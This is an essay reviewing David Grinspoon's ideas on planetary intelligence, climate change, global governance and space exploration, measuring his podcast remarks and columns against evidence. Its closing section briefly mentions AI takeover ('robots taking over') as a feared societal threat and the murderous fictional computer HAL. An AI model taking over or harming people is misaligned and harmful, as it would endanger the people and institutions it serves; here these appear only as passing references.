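Here S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P the amount each person emits, N the largest population the planet can hold, B the natural birth rate, and ΔT the warming that civilization can tolerate. The ratio compares how fast a population of size N would heat the planet beyond that limit with how fast the population changes. If γ is greater than 1, the climate changes faster than the population, which then crashes within a few generations. Lower emissions per person and a greater tolerance for heat both reduce γ.

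In one run of the model, which starts from Earth's conditions in 1850, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and halves the population within three centuries. That date is too late for the run to be a forecast for Earth, where warming is already under way. The authors place γ above 1 for today's civilization but do not calculate it, so γ is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for measuring the present risk.

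The paper places the Sapiezoic eon at the last stage and spells the name three ways, none of them Grinspoon's. The eon would begin when a civilization's wise management of itself and its wise management of its planet were the same thing. A benevolent dictator would arguably not count, because the control would be local. The podcast title left unclear whether the Sapiezoic has already begun. Under this definition, it has not if Earth is still an immature technosphere, and the present needs another name.

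How a planet would get there is less clear. Frank and colleagues want knowledge of global effects to feed back into behaviour, perhaps with the help of artificial intelligence. They argue that this needs no central authority, since democracies and other complex systems can coordinate from below. They also ask "sustainability for whom?" and concede that what is best for a group may not suit its members. They model the transition on single cells joining to form bodies, which also had to overcome cheating. But the cells in a body usually carry the same genes, so each one gains when the body thrives, while countries have no built-in common interest. Bodies also evolved through competition among enormous numbers of organisms, and there is only one Earth. The best reply from Frank and colleagues is that people, unlike cells, have some idea of what is happening to them.

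### Whether self-regulation is intelligence

Someone could accept all four stages and still deny that a self-regulating planet is intelligent. A thermostat regulates a room, and even a lifeless planet can regulate its climate, because warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet. Briggs makes a similar complaint in *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, a blog post about the paper. One of the paper's opening examples is slime mould that finds its way through a maze, which Briggs thinks is just following an algorithm.

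The dispute goes back to the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, on which the paper builds. They proposed that living things keep Earth habitable through negative feedback. Some biologists objected that natural selection could not produce such a system, because planets do not reproduce. Frank and colleagues acknowledge these critics and cite more recent work on how selection might favour stabilizing feedbacks.

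Their own answer uses oxygen as its example. On a planet without life, chemical reactions may raise or lower the amount of oxygen in the air, but the change is not a signal to anything. In a biosphere, living things respond to the change, and their responses alter the state of the whole. The authors add that bacteria can sense their surroundings, communicate and even learn, so knowing in this minimal sense, which need not involve awareness, is much older than brains. "We don't mean consciousness," Frank said in WPR's *The new science of 'planetary intelligence'*, a radio interview broadcast in April 2025.

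This deals with the thermostat example, because a thermostat has nothing at stake in the room's temperature. It works less well for the biosphere. Each microbe responds to oxygen for its own sake, and a further argument is needed to show that the biosphere as a whole uses the signal to sustain itself. Life also has a mixed record as a regulator, since the microbes that filled the air with oxygen helped freeze the planet. Frank told WPR that the biosphere regulates Earth much as a body holds its temperature at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, but Earth's average temperature has swung by tens of degrees.

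Some of the supporting biology is also weaker than Frank and colleagues imply in their paper. They mention the apparent ability of underground fungal networks to direct nutrients to parts of a forest under stress. In 2023 the ecologists Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field studies and found that popular claims about such networks went well beyond the evidence.

Grinspoon's Sapiezoic eon doesn't depend on any of this. It requires people to understand what they are doing to the planet and act on that understanding, and nobody doubts that people are intelligent. But without the claim that microbes know things, planetary intelligence starts to look like a grand name for effective international cooperation, and the theory would have little to add about how to achieve it.

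### How he tells it to the public

Grinspoon left out nearly all of this apparatus when he spoke to Mat Kaplan on The Planetary Society's podcast *Planetary Radio*, sixteen days after the paper appeared online. He said that people were at "an early stage" of using their awareness to change how they live on the planet, and that the process was frustratingly slow. He said they already had the technical tools, but that it was "a whole other question" whether they had the "social technology", and he did not try to answer it. He described Terra Sapiens as a future for both humanity and Earth, in which people learn to "think like the planet that we are".

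He did offer a mechanism, enlightened self-interest. China's leaders wanted to stop burning coal, he said, because people could barely breathe in Beijing. The example was already dated, since Beijing had cut its fine-particle pollution by more than half since 2013, partly by moving coal burning elsewhere and filtering the smoke. China's coal use went on to reach new records. A government has good reason to remove soot because it harms the people nearby, but much less reason to cut carbon dioxide. Still, China has built more solar and wind power than any other country, largely for its own economic reasons, so self-interest can help limit climate change when the cleaner technology is cheap.

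Grinspoon had "no doubt" that in a hundred years people would have completely stopped using fossil fuels and would wonder why it had taken so long, as they now do about whaling. That comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, but whalers found other markets, adopted faster ships, and killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Commercial whaling largely stopped only after governments agreed to a moratorium in 1982, more than a century after kerosene became available.

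On other podcasts he put more weight on institutions. The notes for Insert:Human's *Planet Changing with David Grispoon* (2022) list "the need for global governance" among his themes, along with the humility to admit how little people know. DemystifySci advertised an interview about the 2022 paper by calling planets "powerful beings", although the paper quotes Margulis's view that Gaia is less a single living thing than a huge set of interacting ecosystems. Researchers have found more modest uses for the concept. Cowing (2026), in *Planetary Biotechnospheres, Biotechnosignatures and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, reports on a paper that applies it to how combined systems of life and technology might evolve.

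The programme entry for SXSW London's *Can a Planet be Intelligent?* (2026) announced a half-hour session with Grinspoon on 3 June about whether humanity might become "the first civilization to consciously manage a planet". "First" is a bold claim in astrobiology, since Frank and colleagues had argued that any civilization people detect will probably be older than their own and may have become a mature technosphere long ago. "Manage a planet" also goes further than their paper, in which a mature civilization spends much of its effort managing itself so that its activities stay within the planet's limits.

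## Columns and interviews on climate, war, technology and AI

In the weeks before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, Grinspoon hosted *Earth in Human Hands, with David Grinspoon*, a StarTalk episode about his new book. His guest was Andrew Revkin, who had written the Dot Earth blog for The New York Times. According to the episode's summary, some people at the extremes of the climate debate considered both men too hopeful.

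They drew some of their hope from the debate itself, which they suggested might be what "our global mind looks like when it's trying to figure things out". This generous idea fits Grinspoon's older notion that a planet can be intelligent, but he had already given a less flattering account of the debate on the same programme. In StarTalk's *Extended Classic*, a 2016 reissue of an episode recorded a few years earlier, he said that people naturally find it hard to believe they could be changing something as big as Earth, and that those with a financial interest had exploited this disbelief. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on it in public.

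### The twisted gift

The reissue includes a new segment, recorded shortly before the book came out, in which Grinspoon argues for hope. He called global warming a tragedy in the short run but a "twisted gift" in the long run. He reasoned that technology capable of changing the planet will not go away, so people will have to learn to handle it well, and warming is forcing them to start. He said that what they learn about the climate will later allow them to prevent the next ice age. They will also be able to deflect asteroids, so humanity could eventually prevent far more extinctions than it causes.

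The part about asteroids holds up fairly well. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART probe into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened the moon's orbital period by about half an hour. In its summary of Grinspoon's column on the test, the magazine calls it "one giant leap for humanity". The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, but asteroids that size hit Earth only about once in 100 million years, so there is probably time to improve deflection methods.

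He said that impacts and ice ages had killed many more species than people now threaten. His argument is weaker for ice ages. One glaciation, about 445 million years ago, wiped out most marine species, but the ice ages of the past 2.6 million years, the kind he hopes to prevent, drove comparatively few species to extinction because most could move as the climate shifted. He also weighed current losses against future rescues that depend on people still being around, and still interested, many thousands or millions of years from now.

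### "Human up" and global governance

Grinspoon's practical advice is mostly conventional. He told StarTalk's listeners that nuclear power should be part of the answer, that natural gas was at best a stopgap, and that giant sunshades in orbit should wait until people know what they are doing. He also said that fossil fuels will run out, so people will have to give them up anyway. That is true, but burning the coal, oil and gas already discovered would heat the planet far beyond any agreed limit long before they ran out.

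He went further in *Human up to tackle climate change!*, an August 2021 interview with Amanda Christensen for the podcast ideaXme. He wanted people to stop using fossil fuels as fast as possible, change how they farm, and build cities from materials that reflect more sunlight. He counted even tree planting as geoengineering, because it is a deliberate attempt to alter the planet. He said spraying particles into the stratosphere to dim the sun would be a "desperate last resort", but he thought researching it was fine. In 2016 he had flatly rejected doing it, so his position had perhaps softened a little.

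The title comes from a slogan he had used since at least 2016. "We have to human up to the fact that we are planet changers," he told Christensen, adding that this was frightening because nobody really knows how to do the job. He was partly answering environmentalists who say Earth would be better off without people, a view he called defeatist. He prefers to think of humanity as a child who is only starting to learn not to make a mess.

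His interview with the Real Organic Project, a certification scheme run by American organic farmers, uses the same metaphor in its title, *Childhood's End: What Kind Of Planet Changers Do We Want To Be?* Farmers are a good audience for that question, since agriculture takes up almost half of the world's habitable land. But growing up would not settle it for them, because two farmers who both fully understood their effect on the planet could reasonably choose different methods. Organic farms avoid synthetic fertilizer, but their yields are about a fifth lower on average, so they need more land to grow the same amount of food.

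Christensen also asked Grinspoon what he hoped for from COP26, the United Nations climate conference due that November in Glasgow. He wanted governments to set up an international regime with political and economic tools to speed up a change already under way. He distinguished this "global governance" from a world government, which he thought might come one day but was neither urgent nor realistic. He argued that some global governance already exists, because even countries that disagree about almost everything trade with one another and accept each other's money. Carbon taxes and emissions trading could grow out of that system.

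Money is a poor model for this, though. A shopkeeper accepts dollars because other people will accept them too, so nobody has to enforce the arrangement. But every country is tempted to wait for others to cut emissions, so a carbon regime needs a way to make staying out expensive. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a club of countries with a common carbon price should put tariffs on imports from everyone else. The European Union's levy on the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods, which took effect in January 2026, is a limited version of that idea.

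Events since the interview give Grinspoon some support. The governments in Glasgow finished the rules for trading carbon credits between countries, and carbon prices now cover more than a quarter of the world's emissions, although many are too low to change much. Grinspoon had also told Christensen that China was at least talking about phasing out coal and would eventually do so, but in Glasgow India, with China's backing, got a promise to "phase out" coal power weakened to "phase down".

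### Space as an antidote to war

Judging by its place in Sky & Telescope's list of his columns, Grinspoon's *Searching for Intelligence on Earth* dates from about 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. The magazine's summary reads, "Space exploration can serve as an antidote to war. And vice versa." "Vice versa" presumably means that war can also undo exploration.

Events that year supported the second sentence. The European Space Agency stopped working with Russia on the Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, which had been months from launch and will now leave in 2028 at the earliest. The first sentence is harder to support. Americans and Russians kept living together aboard the International Space Station, which is impressive, but their cooperation did nothing visible to stop the fighting.

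National rivalry has also driven funding for much of the space exploration that might ease it. In StarTalk's *Return to Venus with David Grinspoon* (2026), Grinspoon described how Wernher von Braun built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and later helped design the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. When the conversation turned to India's plans for Venus, he joked that he and his colleagues might tell Congress not to cut their budgets because competitors were going there. A race to Venus is certainly a safer outlet for national pride than a missile race. This supports the claim that space exploration can substitute for some kinds of conflict, which is weaker than the claim that it is an antidote to war.

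### Long trends and short deadlines

*Seeing Through the Smoke* is from 2023 or later, because it follows a column about evidence, published in March 2023, that Venus has active volcanoes. According to the magazine's summary, a haze of climate disasters hides people's possible futures, but "long-term trends leave room for optimism". The summary doesn't name the trends.

Solar panels cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010. When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme put the figure at 2.8°C under existing policies. But carbon dioxide in the air rose by a record amount in 2024.

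The usual objection to taking the long view is that it makes the present seem less urgent. Chuck Nice, the comedian who co-hosts StarTalk, raised this with Grinspoon when he heard about the twisted gift. Nice worried that someone who denied climate change would conclude that Exxon was doing everyone a favour. He then said that people must still get off fossil fuels, and Grinspoon agreed, saying that humanity had to grow up and accept limits. When Grinspoon predicted to Christensen that fossil fuels would be gone in a hundred years, he told her, "I'm not saying we have 100 years to wait." He later repeated the prediction on *Planetary Radio*.

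So Grinspoon doesn't make the mistake himself. His prediction is still a weak guide to future warming, which depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit, not only on when they stop. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 50 years, the total would be half of 42 × 50, or 1,050 billion tonnes, which would add roughly 0.5°C to the 1.4°C of warming so far. If the decline took 100 years, it would add about 0.9°C. Grinspoon's prediction would come true in both cases, but the slower decline would leave the world almost half a degree hotter, enough to make a large difference to coral reefs, ice sheets and crops.

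Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether hopeful messages make people complacent. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave people optimistic or pessimistic accounts of progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic account felt less at risk and were less motivated to act. In a much larger experiment in 63 countries, published in 2024, gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information online but did not make them work harder at a task that paid for planting trees.

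The climate scientist Kate Marvel took a different line from Grinspoon's when she appeared on his StarTalk show in November 2018. According to the announcement by Mullen (2018), she explained why it is appropriate to be an alarmist about something genuinely alarming, though she still had hope. A speaker can be alarmed about the next twenty years and confident about the next thousand, but has to decide which to emphasise in a limited time, and Grinspoon usually emphasises his long-term confidence.

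### Which humans should "human up"

The other common objection, which Grinspoon conceded to Holland in 2018, is that words like "humanity" hide who did the damage. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg of Lund University argued in 2014 that a small number of British factory owners, not the species as a whole, chose to burn coal. The owners adopted steam power because it suited them, they argued, and the benefits and harms have been unequal ever since. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels, and all of Africa about 3 percent.

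Grinspoon had faced a similar objection on StarTalk some years before he spoke to Holland. When a listener asked about industry in Asia, he replied that developing countries were copying the rich world's success in "really messing up the atmosphere". He said that in one sense they had a right to pollute because others had, but that everyone shares one atmosphere, so it was in everyone's interest to help them get better technology.

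That answer is better than the slogan because it covers both unequal blame and who should do something about it. But rich countries have been slow to act on that interest. In 2024 they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for poorer countries by 2035, though those countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

The objection is also stronger against Grinspoon's call to "human up" than against his comparisons of planets. An astronomer comparing planets can reasonably treat humanity as one thing, since the atmosphere mixes everyone's carbon dioxide and a telescope couldn't distinguish whose it was. But a moral demand has to be addressed to someone, and in telling humanity to "human up," Grinspoon asks the same of an oil executive as of a farmer in Niger who has never owned a car.

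### Hope from the stars

Grinspoon also draws optimism from astrobiology. *Popular Science Writings*, the list on his website, summarizes his 2013 column "Cosmic Optimism" as claiming that the galaxy probably contains a growing number of advanced civilizations. He explained why in StarTalk's *Revisiting the Drake Equation with David Grinspoon*, recorded in 2024. Civilizations go through an unstable, immature phase, which people may be in now. Those that survive it have learned to live sustainably and know enough to avoid being wiped out, so they last an enormously long time. He guessed that the galaxy has about a thousand civilizations today, with a range from zero to a million.

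Even if the guess is right, it is little evidence of humanity's chances. If one new civilization appears every thousand years, the rate he used in his lectures, and only one in a thousand survives its immature phase but then lasts a billion years, the average lifetime is about a million years. That gives a thousand civilizations at any one time, which is his figure. The total would be that high because the few survivors last so long, even though 999 out of every 1,000 civilizations fail at humanity's stage.

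Grinspoon seems to know that the hard part is missing. When a listener in the same episode asked what the panel would most like to understand about life on another planet, he said he wanted to know how its inhabitants create a global technological civilization that survives itself.

Asked on StarTalk in 2026 what he feared most for the search for life, Grinspoon talked about Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft that launched in October 2024 and should reach Jupiter in 2030. He took comfort in thinking that by then there would be a different administration, but still a NASA and a team to run the mission. He feared most that things would go so wrong that nobody would be left to operate it, though he did not expect that to happen. He acknowledged that governments can also cancel projects. In 2025 the White House proposed switching off several working spacecraft, including one already at Jupiter,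 but Congress rejected most of the cuts.

### What he has said about AI

Grinspoon says very little about AI in these conversations and doesn't develop a view of its risks. His clearest remark comes from the older part of the reissued StarTalk episode, recorded while its usual host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, was away filming *Cosmos*, which aired in 2014. A listener's class had been debating what would bring down society, including robots, nuclear terrorism and pandemics. Grinspoon chose climate change because it was already happening. Robots taking over might be scary in the future, he said, but "it's not the thing that keeps me up at night". He added that the world would change rapidly as computers got smarter, that people might not like all of the changes, and that it was good to have this "on our radar".

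This ranking was reasonable at the time, but Grinspoon gave it as a judgement about "right now", so it doesn't show how he would rank the same dangers today. Neither does his answer about genetic and digital code at the Long Now seminar, because he was guessing what frightens the public.

Students at Duke Kunshan University in China interviewed Grinspoon about technology for their PETAL lab, which studies the ethics of planetary science and AI. He was the lab's first interviewee, and it published his answers as audio recordings. One student picked up his analogy about cigarette lighters and wizards, and asked how people could tell whether a new technology was a harmless lighter or destructive "magic". Another asked whether technology might one day turn people into "AI humans".

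The lighter question is difficult because a technology can look harmless for decades. Engineers welcomed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because, unlike the refrigerants they replaced, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. A simple test at the time would have put them among the lighters, and more than forty years passed before anyone realised that the chemicals threatened the ozone layer.

Later interviewers mostly did not ask Grinspoon about AI. Christensen introduced herself as a researcher on deepfakes and AI but asked him only about Venus, climate and his life. When a StarTalk listener asked about life not based on carbon, he explained that silicon's stiff bonds make it a poor substitute and did not mention computers. In the 2024 episode he said that some people expect the first alien life humans come to know to be made in a laboratory, but he was talking about synthetic organisms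 rather than AI. In the StarTalk episode of February 2026, AI came up only in a joke about HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
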